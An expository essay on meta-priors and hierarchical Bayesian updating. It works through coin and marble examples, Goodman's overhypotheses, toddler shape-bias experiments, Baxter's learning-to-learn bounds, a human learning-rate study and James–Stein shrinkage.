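# Meta-priors and hierarchical Bayesian updating: should the prior over a prior be updated from experience?

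## Priors, meta-priors and three ways of updating them

In Bayesian statistics and epistemology, a reasoner holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule when evidence arrives. The prior is the set of probabilities the reasoner assigns before taking a given body of evidence into account, and the posterior is the set the reasoner holds after applying the rule. A meta-prior, which statisticians usually call a hyperprior, is a probability distribution over possible priors. It suits a reasoner who is unsure which prior to start from and wants to settle that from experience. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether this helps, partly because they use "updating the prior" for different operations.

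Some of the core ideas of Bayesian epistemology appear in a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. Pierre-Simon Laplace then applied the method across the sciences and represented ignorance with uniform priors, which spread probability evenly over the possibilities (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025, *The Bayesian Way*). The rival frequentist school dominated most of the twentieth century. Frequentists treat the unknown quantity as a fixed number without a probability distribution, so they use no prior. Bayesian methods revived late in the century, largely because new algorithms made the calculations feasible.

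### Bayes' rule and a coin

Write $\theta$ for the unknown quantity and $D$ for the data. Bayes' rule is

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}.$$

On the right, $p(\theta)$ is the prior and $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data if $\theta$ has that value. The denominator $p(D)$ is the likelihood averaged over every value of $\theta$, weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one. Updating probabilities in this way is called conditioning.

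Vyshemirsky (2021) applies the rule to a coin in *Uncertainty Assessment and Bayesian Computation*, a set of course notes from the University of Glasgow. The coin's chance of landing heads is $\theta$, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Ten tosses give seven heads. The likelihood is $120\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$, and its average under the prior is 1/11, because a uniform prior makes each of the eleven possible head counts equally probable. Dividing the likelihood by this average gives the posterior density $1320\,\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$.

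The prior and posterior here are both beta distributions, with densities proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$. The uniform prior is Beta(1,1) and the posterior is Beta(8,4). Observing $y$ heads in $n$ tosses updates a Beta($a$, $b$) prior to a Beta($a+y$, $b+n-y$) posterior, so $a$ and $b$ act like running counts of heads and tails. The mean of a beta distribution is $a/(a+b)$, which for Beta(8,4) is two thirds. This is a weighted average of the prior mean, 0.5, and the observed frequency, 0.7, with weights 2/12 and 10/12.

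Vyshemirsky then tosses the coin ten more times and gets six heads. With Beta(8,4) now as the prior, the posterior is Beta(14,8), and the probability of heads on the next toss is 14/22, or about 0.64. Processing all twenty tosses at once would have given the same posterior. People often describe this uncontroversial step as updating the prior. *Priors*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, calls that usage technically incorrect but convenient, because the prior itself doesn't change and the posterior is used as the prior in the next inference.

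A prior determines how a reasoner responds to evidence as well as the probability they start with. The same page describes a barrel of red and white balls. If each ball got its colour independently, with some unknown chance of red, every red ball drawn raises the probability that the next one is red, but if the barrel holds exactly ten of each colour, every red ball drawn lowers it. Reasoners with these two priors can both start at one half and then move in opposite directions on the same evidence. Good data will therefore not automatically correct the errors caused by a badly chosen prior, which is a large part of the reason to learn the prior itself.

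### Adding a layer

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are hyperparameters, which means that they fix the shape of a prior. In the coin example the reasoner simply chose them. A reasoner who does not know what to choose can put a probability distribution over them instead, and that distribution is the meta-prior. Writing $\eta$ for the hyperparameters, the whole model becomes

$$p(D, \theta, \eta) = p(D \mid \theta)\;p(\theta \mid \eta)\;p(\eta).$$

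This is a joint distribution, a single probability distribution over all the unknowns together. Read from right to left, it describes drawing a shape for the prior, then a bias for the coin from that prior, then the tosses. Replacing $p(\eta)$ with $p(\eta \mid \zeta)\,p(\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ fixes the shape of the meta-prior, adds another layer. One can repeat this any number of times, but the last factor is always the top layer, and the reasoner has to supply it outright.

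Suppose the coin came either from ordinary change or from a magician. The reasoner would use Beta(50,50) for ordinary change, which keeps the bias close to one half, and Beta(1,1) for the magician, whose coin could have any bias. The meta-prior gives each prior a probability of one half. Sosa and colleagues set out the arithmetic for mixtures of this kind. The reasoner updates each candidate prior in the usual way, multiplies its weight by the probability of the data under the original prior, and then rescales the weights to sum to one.

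Seven heads in ten tosses has a probability of 0.091 under the flat prior and 0.120 under the near-fair prior, so the weight on "ordinary change" rises from 0.50 to 0.57. This lopsided result favours the near-fair coin because the flat prior also spreads probability over much more lopsided results, such as nine or ten heads, and has less left for seven. Ten heads in ten tosses has a probability of only 0.0015 under the near-fair prior, so that result would raise the weight on "magician" to 0.98. The chance of heads on the next toss is 0.58 after seven heads and 0.91 after ten.

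A single coin is weak evidence about $\eta$, as the move from 0.50 to 0.57 suggests. A reasoner who handles many coins from one source, or many bags of marbles from one factory, can learn much more about $\eta$.

### Conditioning, plugging in, and replacing the model

The magician example uses only Bayes' rule. The hyperparameters are unknowns in the joint distribution, just as the coin's bias is, and the tosses shift the probabilities of both. Calling the factor $p(\theta \mid \eta)$ a "prior" doesn't change the arithmetic. If this is what someone means by updating the prior, then a Bayesian who has written down the joint distribution should do it. That distribution already determines how the meta-prior responds to every possible run of tosses, and holding the meta-prior fixed would break Bayes' rule. One can still doubt that the extra layer was worth writing down, because averaging $\eta$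 out in advance leaves a single prior over $\theta$ that makes the same predictions.

A second operation looks similar and is not the same. Under the name of empirical Bayes, statisticians use the data to pick one best value of the hyperparameters, $\hat\eta$, and then carry on as if they had known it from the start. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, set the two calculations side by side. In the notation used here, the full layered answer is

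$$p(\theta \mid D) = \int p(\theta \mid D, \eta)\;p(\eta \mid D)\;d\eta,$$

while the plug-in answer is $p(\theta \mid D, \hat\eta)$. The integral averages over every shape the prior might have, and the plug-in keeps one. In the magician example with seven heads in ten, the near-fair prior had made the data more probable, so the plug-in selects it and drops the magician, who still had 43% of the weight. The forecast for the next toss becomes 0.52 instead of 0.58.

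Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian of the last century, thought this worse than not being a Bayesian at all. He objected that it uses the same data twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it, so the result no longer expresses coherent belief under any joint distribution. His contemporary I. J. Good treated the plug-in as an approximation to the full calculation. On that view, it works well when the data determine $\eta$ precisely, typically because there are many groups to learn from, and badly when they do not. Polson and colleagues accept Good's view but argue that the full calculation now takes so little computation that the shortcut is hard to justify. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) points out that in some problems, where the data never fully determine the answer, the two methods can disagree however large the sample grows. Both camps accept that experience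 may inform the prior, but they disagree about how to do this without overstating what one knows.

The third, more drastic operation is to discard the joint distribution, meta-prior included, and write another. Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails for a hundred tosses. A person would spot the pattern in seconds, but a reasoner who began with Beta(1,1) now holds Beta(51,51) and gives the next toss a fifty-fifty chance. The magician's meta-prior does not help, since both of its candidates also give a probability of one half. Every layer of the model treats the tosses as independent given $\theta$, so their order does not affect the calculation, and no distribution over $a$ and $b$ can change that. Using the pattern therefore requires a new joint distribution.

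Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe this as a division of labour. The "Bayesian agent" is a fiction, often approximated in software, that has a prior over a fixed set of hypotheses and learns only by conditioning. It can never come to believe a hypothesis outside the support of its prior, meaning the set of hypotheses to which the prior gives some probability. The statistician using the agent can go beyond that set by simulating data from the fitted model, comparing them with the real data, and changing the model if the two look different.

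In their own work on American voting, they first fitted a model in which each state had its own baseline level of Republican support but income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs of the survey averages against the fitted curves showed that the effect of income differed between states. They then let it vary by state in the model, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that either model was true. Within each model, conditioning let them use data from other states to improve estimates for small states with few respondents, but it was not how they moved from one model to the next. Gelman (2010), in *Bayes, Jeffreys, Prior Distributions and the Philosophy of Statistics*, borrows terms from the philosophy of science, calling inference within a model "normal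 science" and the replacement of a model that fails "scientific revolution".

A committed Bayesian can answer that the reasoner with the alternating coin should have given alternation a small probability at the outset, in which case conditioning would have found it. For alternation that is true. Gelman and Shalizi reply that however many specifications a statistician thinks of, there are always others that had not come to mind. Nor do they think a catch-all hypothesis of "none of the above" repairs the gap. Even if one could work out how probable the catch-all makes the data, including it would generally change the posterior substantially and not just nudge it. I would put the upshot like this

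A committed Bayesian might still reply that the fault lay in the list of hypotheses, not in the rule for revising them. That is fair up to a point. It means that the same revision can be conditioning for one reasoner and replacement for another, depending on which hypotheses each had listed beforehand. But Bayes' rule does not determine which model a reasoner should adopt once their list has failed, so whether experience should change the prior is a real question in this case, and answering it requires something other than Bayes' rule.

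### One prior or several?

A long comment thread shows how easy it is to confuse these operations. The thread is on Wei Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), a LessWrong post about why humans are any good at philosophy. One commenter said that some agents are very confident in their priors and update them slowly. Another did not see what "update speed" could mean for a Bayesian, since each coin toss calls for exactly one application of Bayes' rule, which has no parameter for speed.

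The first commenter replied with the example of a magician's coin. Two people can both give heads a probability of one half yet react differently to ten heads in a row. Someone who has watched a thousand tosses of the coin, half of them heads, will barely change their estimate, while someone who knows only that the coin is a magician's and is biased in an unknown direction will change it a lot. If Beta(501,501) represents the first person's beliefs and Beta(1,1) the second's, ten heads raise the mean from 0.5 to 0.505 for the first and to 0.92 for the second.

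The second commenter answered that these were different priors, not different speeds. When the first suggested that "other priors" might represent an agent's confidence in its own uncertainty, the second objected that there is only one prior, and that beliefs about how certain one is are not separate from beliefs about the world. After many more exchanges they found that they hardly disagreed, and the second conceded that the wording "priors that result in slow updating" would have been acceptable.

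The second commenter was right about conditioning. A beta prior carries both a best guess, $a/(a+b)$, and a firmness, $a+b$, and even a reasoner with a meta-prior has one joint distribution. The first commenter was also right that it helps to talk about the guess and the firmness separately. Neither point supports or refutes the post's claim that a Bayesian agent with a particular fixed prior, built from computer programs, could never realise that this prior is wrong. That claim is about replacing the model, not about how fast the agent updates.

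Distinguishing these operations leaves two questions about meta-priors. The first is whether a reasoner who adds a layer, by spreading probability over several priors and letting experience shift the weights, ends up with more accurate probabilities than one who commits to a single prior. This includes whether any gain remains when the top layer is badly chosen.

The second question is whether the extra layer is safe when it governs evaluative words. In the coin example, "heads" keeps meaning the same side of the coin however much the reasoner learns about priors, and each toss can count against a bad forecast. Suppose instead that the reasoner is learning which acts are good, and the upper layer holds general beliefs about what kind of thing goodness is. Experience that revises those beliefs may also change what the reasoner accepts as evidence of goodness. The reasoner could then mistake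 a change in what "good" refers to for a discovery about which things are good.

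## How a layered model learns its prior from experience

The argument for an extra layer is strongest when a reasoner meets many cases of the same kind. The magician's single coin gave little evidence about which prior was right, but fifty coins from the same source would usually show it, and the reasoner would then start with a much better prior for the fifty-first coin than for the first. That improvement comes entirely from the record of the earlier coins, which in a layered model can affect the prior for the new coin only through the top layer.

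### Up to the top layer and back down

Take $N$ bags of marbles. Bag $i$ has its own unknown share of black marbles, $\theta_i$, and a few draws from it make up the data $D_i$. The hyperparameters $\eta$ describe the population that all the bags come from. The joint distribution is

$$p(\eta)\;\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(\theta_i \mid \eta)\;p(D_i \mid \theta_i),$$

which has three levels: data given parameters, parameters given hyperparameters, and the meta-prior on the hyperparameters.

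To carry evidence to the top, the reasoner first asks how probable each value of $\eta$ makes the draws from each bag, averaging over what the bag might contain:

$$p(D_i \mid \eta) = \int p(D_i \mid \theta_i)\;p(\theta_i \mid \eta)\;d\theta_i.$$

Multiplying these numbers together, and weighting by the meta-prior, gives new probabilities for $\eta$:

$$p(\eta \mid D_1,\dots,D_N) \propto p(\eta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(D_i \mid \eta).$$

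The way back down is another average. The reasoner mixes the candidate priors according to their new weights, and the result is the prior for a bag that nobody has touched yet:

$$p(\theta_{\text{new}} \mid D_1,\dots,D_N) = \int p(\theta_{\text{new}} \mid \eta)\;p(\eta \mid D_1,\dots,D_N)\;d\eta.$$

The reasoner then updates this prior on draws from the new bag in the usual way. If the reasoner had fixed $\eta$ at the start, the first $N$ bags would not affect the prior for the next one.

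In a small example, a reasoner gives even odds to two possible worlds. In the one-colour world, every bag of marbles is all black or all white, with equal chances. In the mixed world, every bag is half black and half white. The reasoner draws two marbles from each of three bags, putting the first back before drawing the second, and the two marbles match in all three bags. A match is certain in the one-colour world and has a probability of one half in the mixed world, so each match doubles the odds in favour of the one-colour world. After three matches, the odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9.

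The reasoner now draws a black marble from a fourth bag. Both worlds gave black an even chance, so the odds stay at 8 to 1, and the probability that the next draw from this bag is also black is

$$\tfrac{8}{9}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{9}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{17}{18} \approx 0.94.$$

Someone who watched the same draws but kept the two worlds at even odds would say 0.75. Before seeing the first marble from the fourth bag, both people would have given black a probability of one half. But the first person had learned from the earlier bags how much evidence a single marble provides.

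If any of the three pairs had failed to match, the one-colour world would have been impossible and the updated forecast would have dropped to 0.5, while the fixed one stayed at 0.75. The fixed forecast is therefore too low in the one-colour world and too high in the mixed world. Updating can still give a worse forecast by chance. In the mixed world, all three pairs match one time in eight, and the updated forecast of 0.94 is then further than 0.75 from the true probability of 0.5. This happens less often with more bags.

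### Overhypotheses

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point with bags of marbles in 1955. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some held only black marbles and others only white. They then draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that all the marbles in it are black. One marble is poor evidence for that on its own, so the conclusion depends on a more general belief that each bag in the stack holds marbles of one colour. Goodman called such a belief an overhypothesis.

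In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (2007), the cognitive scientists Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum widened the term "overhypothesis" to cover any abstract knowledge that sets up the hypotheses at the level below, and showed how conditioning could produce such knowledge. On their account, learning an overhypothesis means learning a prior. They had already offered this account in a 2006 conference paper, *Learning Overhypotheses*, as an answer to people who ask where the priors in Bayesian models of thought come from.

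Their model for the marbles is

$$\alpha \sim \text{Exponential}(\lambda), \qquad \beta \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1),$$

$$\theta_i \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha\beta), \qquad y_i \mid n_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(\theta_i),$$

where "$\sim$" means "has the distribution". The bottom line of the model is the count $y_i$ of each colour in $n_i$ independent draws from bag $i$. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two colours. The vector $\beta$ is the average mix of colours across the whole stack, and the number $\alpha$ governs how closely each bag sticks to that average. At the top sits $\lambda$, the mean of the distribution for $\alpha$, which Kemp and colleagues set to 1. They found that other values made little difference to the general pattern of results.

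With two colours, the prior for a bag is Beta($\alpha\beta_1$, $\alpha\beta_2$). So $\beta$ is the prior's best guess and $\alpha$ is its firmness, the two quantities that the commenters in the "update speed" argument had trouble keeping apart. Here the reasoner learns both from experience. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is black is

$$\frac{\alpha\beta_1 + 1}{\alpha + 1}.$$

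If black and white are equally common overall, this comes to 0.55 when $\alpha$ is 10, 0.75 when $\alpha$ is 1, and 0.99 when $\alpha$ is 0.02. A low $\alpha$ expresses Goodman's overhypothesis mathematically. Kemp and colleagues averaged over the posterior for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ instead of using a single estimate of each.

They tried the model on a task that Richard Nisbett and other psychologists had given adults in 1983. The participants imagined exploring a Pacific island and meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of a tribe called the Barratos. Most concluded that nearly all Barratos were brown, but they gave a much lower figure for obesity, often explaining that skin colour is uniform within a tribe and body weight is not. The simulation replaced bags with tribes and used data on 20 members from each of 20 tribes. Half the tribes were entirely brown and half entirely white, while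 obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%.

After seeing one brown member of a new tribe, the model put the expected share of brown members at 0.99. One obese member had far less effect. Matching the average and spread of those obesity rates requires an $\alpha$ of about 14. By the formula above, a single obese member then raises the estimate only from 0.25 to 0.30. Kemp and colleagues also ran a version with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed at their prior averages. It gave 0.75 for both traits, because data from the first twenty tribes could not affect its estimates for the twenty-first.

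The data on the twenty tribes were invented, and nobody knows what variety the participants had seen among people. The simulation shows that experience like this would be enough to produce their judgements, but it isn't evidence that they formed them that way.

Kemp and colleagues divided 64 draws evenly among different numbers of one-colour bags and found that their model learned an overhypothesis best from two draws per bag, from as many bags as possible. With 32 draws from each of two bags, the model's estimates were precise for those two bags but uncertain for bags in general. With two draws from each of 32 bags, it assigned a high probability to bags being uniform in colour. With one draw from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about uniformity, because a single marble can't show whether the marbles in a bag match.

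That result depends on how the model relates the bags to each other. In the hand-worked example, six matching draws from a single bag would have given odds of 32 to 1, higher than the 8 to 1 from three pairs. The reasoner assumed that all bags were of one type, so draws from one bag were evidence about the others. In the model of Kemp and colleagues, bags can differ, so a single bag is only one example, however well the reasoner knows its contents.

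A learner can still find out other things about the population from one draw per bag. *Hierarchical models*, a chapter of an online tutorial on probabilistic models, works through a case where every bag mixes red and blue two to one. The learner sees one marble from each of up to twelve bags. Its error about the overall mix shrinks faster than its error about any particular bag, and its estimate for the first bag keeps improving even though it sees no more marbles from that bag. The chapter calls this the blessing of abstraction. When all the draws come from one bag instead, the learner learns quickly about that bag but slowly about the population.

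A layered learner who sees many sparse, noisy examples can become sure of the general pattern before being sure of any single instance. Kemp and colleagues concluded that some of the abstract knowledge children show very early may seem innate only because they learn it so fast.

### Toddlers and the shape bias

By the age of two, children who hear a name for a new object usually extend it to other objects of the same shape rather than to objects of the same colour or texture. Psychologists call this the shape bias. It is an overhypothesis that things with the same name have the same shape, whatever that shape is.

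Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested whether experience could lead children to extend names by shape earlier than usual. They taught eight 17-month-olds four invented names, such as "zup" and "dax", in seven weekly play sessions. Each name went with two objects of the same shape that differed in size, colour and texture. Another eight children had no training. In the tests, an experimenter named an object and asked the child to find another with the same name among three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. A child guessing at random would pick the shape match a third of the time.

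The trained children chose it 88% of the time for the names they had learned and 70% of the time when the names and objects were all new, compared with 34% for the untrained children. Over eight weeks, parents reported that the trained children added an average of 41 new object names to their everyday speech, compared with 14 in the other group. The two groups picked up other kinds of words at similar rates.

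A second experiment compared three groups of eight children to separate the possible causes. One group repeated the original training in six sessions. Another learned four names for the same objects sorted differently, so that two categories were based on colour and two on texture. A third group played with the shape-based pairs without hearing any names. All three groups learned the categories they were trained on, but only the first extended a rule to new objects.

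In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) later used much the same method to teach a different rule. Twelve 17-month-olds learned names for objects that did the same job, such as cutting Play-Doh, but differed in shape and colour. Twelve others played with the objects without hearing names or seeing demonstrations.

| Study and group | Children | Matching choices, trained objects | Matching choices, new objects |
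|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, first experiment: names, shared shape | 8 | 88% | 70% |
| No training | 8 | 36% | 34% |
| Second experiment: names, shared shape | 8 | 66% | 65% |
| Names, colour or texture shared | 8 | 67% | 34% |
| Shared shape, no names | 8 | 62% | 32% |
| Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues: names, shared function | 12 | 57% | 58% |
| Free play | 12 | 38% | 40% |

Matches are by shape in Smith and colleagues' groups and by function in the other two. The only exception is the colour-or-texture group, whose 67% counts matches on whichever property defined the trained category.

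Kemp and colleagues gave their model the features of the eight training objects from the first experiment, two from each of four categories. They allowed for ten possible shapes, ten colours and ten textures so that the model could handle values that were absent from training. The eight objects were enough for the model to prefer the shape match in both tests, slightly more strongly for the trained categories, as the children did. The colour-or-texture group also behaved roughly as we would expect layered learners to, since their four categories shared no single property that an upper layer could learn.

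The results from the group that heard no names are harder for the model to explain. In the model, names are only one way of finding out which objects belong together, so a child who knew that the pairs were categories should have learned the shape rule without them. These children chose the shape match for new objects 32% of the time, which is chance. Kemp and colleagues suggest that the children may never have realised that each pair was meant as a category, but also accept that the model may need to give language a special role. Either could be true, and with eight children per group, the data can at best show that the model predicts the order of the results.

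The function study supports the view that the upper layer is open to experience, since children this age do not normally sort names by function. But Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues note that very similar training had earlier failed to teach toddlers to name things by material. Few of the names toddlers learn depend on material, and the researchers think infants pick up only rules that the rest of their experience strongly supports. The function training also did not reliably speed up vocabulary growth at home. It may have been no more useful there than the preference for shape that the untrained infants already showed.

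### What has to be in place beforehand

A layered model cannot learn its prior entirely from experience. Kemp and colleagues say that some overhypotheses must be innate, and in their own model the learner needs several things before seeing the first marble. It must have the rule by which each level generates the one below, and the distribution at the top. It must also be able to recognise a new colour as a colour and a new shape as a shape. The set of possible overhypotheses is fixed too, and contains every state of knowledge that experience could lead to, even if a real child considers only a few at a time.

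They propose adding levels until the top one is so simple or so general that it could plausibly be innate. In the best-known example, from linguistics, the parse of a sentence depends on a grammar, and the child learns that grammar with the help of a universal grammar that holds for every human language. They still considered it an open question whether layered models can work with such modest starting assumptions.

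The defence of the extra layer therefore depends on how much weaker the top assumption is than the one it replaces. In the marble model, the top assumption is a vague distribution for $\alpha$ and a flat one for $\beta$. A reasoner without the layer could make all the same predictions, but would have to directly specify a prior in which each bag's contents are evidence about the contents of every other bag. Kemp and colleagues note that this prior would look extremely complicated.

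### What a learned prior is worth

Baxter's *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Learning to Learn via Multiple Task Sampling* (1997) quantified the gain. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, an overview Baxter wrote before that paper appeared (posted online in 2020), sets out the argument. The learner faces an environment of related tasks, such as recognising one person's face after another's. A real process generates the tasks with definite frequencies, and Baxter calls the resulting distribution an objective prior because one can sample from it. A learner who used it as their prior would start each new task in the best possible position.

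The learner does not know this distribution, but has a set of candidates that includes it, and a meta-prior over the candidates. They see $m$ examples of each of $n$ tasks. Baxter measures loss as the extra information the learner needs, on average, to encode the next example of a task, compared with someone who already knows the truth about that task. Suppose each task has $k$ parameters of its own and shares another $w$ with every other task in the environment. Adding up the loss over the $m$ examples gives, per task and for large $m$, approximately

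$$\frac{\log m}{2}\left(k + \frac{w}{n}\right).$$

If the learner knew the true prior from the start, the loss would be

$$\frac{\log m}{2}\,k.$$

The difference, $w/n$ inside the bracket, comes from not knowing the prior. It shrinks with more tasks because the learner has to find the shared parameters only once. In image recognition, for example, the shared parameters might pick out useful features of an image, while the others combine those features to recognize a particular face. With $k = 5$ and $w = 1{,}000$, the bracket is 1,005 for a single task, 105 for ten tasks, 15 for a hundred and 6 for a thousand, compared with 5 for a learner who knew the features in advance. If instead a thousand parameters were specific to each task and only five were shared, the bracket would fall from 1,005 to just above 1,000. Learning the prior helps most when the tasks have a lot in common, the learner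 doesn't yet know what that is, and knowing it would leave little to learn about each task.

The formula gives no reduction for a single task, so a reasoner with only one coin gains nothing from Baxter's result.

The theorem assumes that the true prior is among the candidates, and Baxter acknowledges that choosing the candidates still takes guesswork. Learning a prior therefore does not answer David Hume's argument that nothing known before experience justifies projecting past patterns onto new cases. If a learner searches for a small set of useful features in an environment that has none, any set they choose will work badly. Baxter argues that the top-level assumption can be much weaker than the one it replaces, because it is far easier to guess that some small set of useful features exists than to name the features.

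### Learning how fast to learn

The toddler studies involve few children and a model that describes what an ideal learner would conclude. A larger experiment on adults directly tested whether people store a prior for a situation and retrieve it later. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* (Simoens, Braem and colleagues, 2025), people fished for crabs on a screen. A boat took the player to one of six locations around an island, where they dropped a cage several times. On each visit the computer picked a hidden centre for the crabs, and each drop showed where a group of crabs came up near that centre.

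At two of the locations the centre could be almost anywhere, but the crabs stayed close to it. A good player there moves the cage nearly all the way to where the first crabs appeared. At the two locations on the opposite side of the island, the centre was always near the middle of the screen and the crabs scattered widely, so a good player moves the cage only a little. The last two locations were in between. The share of the distance that a player moves is called the learning rate. If $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the hidden centre from visit to visit and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the crabs around it, the best learning rate for the first move is roughly

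$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_s^2}.$$

In terms of the three-level model, the drops are the data, the hidden centre of a visit is the parameter, and each location's two variances are the hyperparameters. The experimenters kept the sum of the variances the same everywhere and made everyone start from the middle of the screen, so that the first miss looked alike at all six locations. Any difference between locations in people's first moves therefore had to come from earlier visits.

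In the first experiment, 50 people made 60 visits of ten drops each, and their first moves were larger where the crabs stayed close to their centre than where they scattered (p = .003). This difference was absent in the first half of the session and present in the second, but the change between the halves was not statistically significant, so the evidence that the difference grew with practice was weak. The second experiment put 53 people in a brain scanner and added 60 short visits of two drops, which gave twice as many first moves to analyse. First moves now differed clearly between the three types of location (p < .001), and the differences grew over the session (p = .011).

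Within a visit, an ideal Bayesian would move less and less as the centre became clear, with a learning rate falling towards zero. The participants' rates fell but levelled off at around 0.3, so they kept responding to noise. The model that fitted them best gave each type of location its own starting rate and let recent misses raise or lower it. It fitted better than the Kalman filter, the statistically optimal procedure for this kind of task.

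Simoens and colleagues therefore have good evidence that people learn how far to trust a first observation in a familiar place and can switch between several learned levels of trust. Every visit had a new hidden centre, so players were applying what they had learned to new cases. But these cases all came from the six locations they knew.

### When new cases are unlike the old ones

In every example so far, the new case came from the same population as the old ones, or from a very similar one. The argument for learning a prior depends on this similarity. Smith and colleagues noted that training toddlers in a laboratory can speed up their word learning at home only if the rule it teaches also holds for the words they meet there.

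Huggins and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners*, worked out how similar the cases have to be, without assuming that the learner's model is true. They measured regret, which is how much worse the learner's forecasts turn out than those of the best fixed parameters chosen with hindsight. They then compared the guaranteed ceiling on regret for a layered prior with the ceiling for separate priors. Suppose one task has plenty of data and another has only two examples, and write $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ for the parameters that would have predicted each of them best. For one natural setting of the variances, the layered prior has the lower ceiling if

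$$4\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert\theta_1\rVert^2 + \lVert\theta_2\rVert^2 + C s^2 d,$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $s^2$ is the prior variance and $C$ is a constant below 0.863. In words, the two tasks must be close together compared with how far each lies from zero, with some slack from the last term. When they are far apart, separate priors have the better guarantee. These are ceilings and not actual losses, so the inequality is a guide to when sharing is safe and cannot prove that it will hurt.

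Huggins and Tenenbaum re-examine a 2011 image-recognition project in which a layered prior reduced accuracy for some categories. The project had 200 object categories, a few with many labelled pictures and most with only a handful. The prior used information from common categories to help recognise rare ones, and accuracy improved for most of them. It fell for some, such as "umbrella" and "merchandise", whose members look unlike anything else in the collection. Adding another layer, which grouped categories by appearance, increased the gains and almost always made the losses larger.

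One response is to let the model learn how much cases vary. With an ordinary bell-shaped prior of fixed width, the upper limit on regret grows with the square of the distance between the right answer and the prior's centre. Huggins and Tenenbaum show that with a suitable meta-prior on the width, the limit grows only logarithmically with that distance, so it is much lower for very unusual cases.

Another is to let the model work out which cases belong together. Kemp and colleagues built a second version of their model for this purpose, because children apply the shape rule to solid objects but go by material for substances. Each kind of thing gets its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the model has to discover how many kinds there are. Its prior over groupings, known as the Chinese restaurant process, takes the categories one at a time. Category $i$ joins an existing kind that already has $n_a$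 members with probability

$$\frac{n_a}{i-1+\gamma},$$

and starts a new kind with probability

$$\frac{\gamma}{i-1+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the value they used, the second category joins the first with probability two thirds and starts a new kind with probability one third. A new category is more likely to join a larger kind, so the prior favours a small number of kinds without ruling out more.

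The model was trained on two examples from each of four categories, two solid and two non-solid. It sorted the categories into two kinds, then matched a new solid item by shape and a new non-solid one by material. It could do this because solidity was among the features it received. If a new case differs from the old ones only in a feature the learner has not recorded, the learner will put it in the old group and give it the old prior. In the island example, if a new tribe's members varied in skin colour, the learner would still have made a forecast of 0.99 after seeing the first brown member, while a reasoner who had learned nothing from the other twenty tribes would have said 0.75.

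## Estimating the prior from the data and counting evidence twice

*The empirical Bayes approach*, a textbook chapter, presents empirical Bayes, the plug-in method from the first section, as a way to avoid having to specify the top layer of a model in advance. In the usual version, statisticians choose the hyperparameters that make all the data together most probable,

$$\hat\eta = \arg\max_{\eta} \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(D_i \mid \eta),$$

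and then condition each $\theta_i$ on its own data, using $p(\theta_i \mid \hat\eta)$ as the prior. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the parameter value that makes the data most probable. Here the statistician averages over the parameters and does the same thing one level up, which I. J. Good called type II maximum likelihood.

### Shrinking several means at once

Suppose there are $N$ groups. Group $i$ has an unknown true mean $\theta_i$ and one measurement $y_i$, whose error is normally distributed with variance 1. The prior for each $\theta_i$ is normal with mean $M$ and variance $A$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of $\theta_i$ is proportional to

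$$\exp\left[-\frac{(y_i-\theta_i)^2}{2} - \frac{(\theta_i-M)^2}{2A}\right].$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta_i$ gives another normal distribution, with mean

$$M + (1-B)(y_i - M), \qquad B = \frac{1}{1+A},$$

and variance $1-B$. The estimate starts at the measurement and moves a share $B$ of the way towards the prior mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage. When the groups barely differ, $A$ is small and the estimates shrink a lot. (The remaining share, $1-B$, is the best learning rate from the crab-fishing game.)

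A statistician who doesn't know $M$ and $A$ can estimate them, because the measurements themselves follow a normal distribution with mean $M$ and variance $A+1$. Their average $\bar y$ estimates $M$, and their scatter, $S = \sum (y_i - \bar y)^2$, shows how large $A$ is. Maximum likelihood sets $1+A$ to $S/N$, or sets $A$ to zero if $S$ is smaller than $N$. Willard James and Charles Stein used a slightly different estimate in 1961, which leads to

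$$\hat\theta_i = \bar y + \left(1 - \frac{N-3}{S}\right)(y_i - \bar y).$$

James and Stein's own version shrank towards a point fixed in advance, with $N-2$ in place of $N-3$. Lindley, a harsh critic of empirical Bayes, proposed shrinking towards the average of the data.

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, another textbook chapter, gives the theorem that made the method famous. With four or more groups, the formula has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true means are. This frequentist result does not require the means to come from a normal prior, or from any prior.

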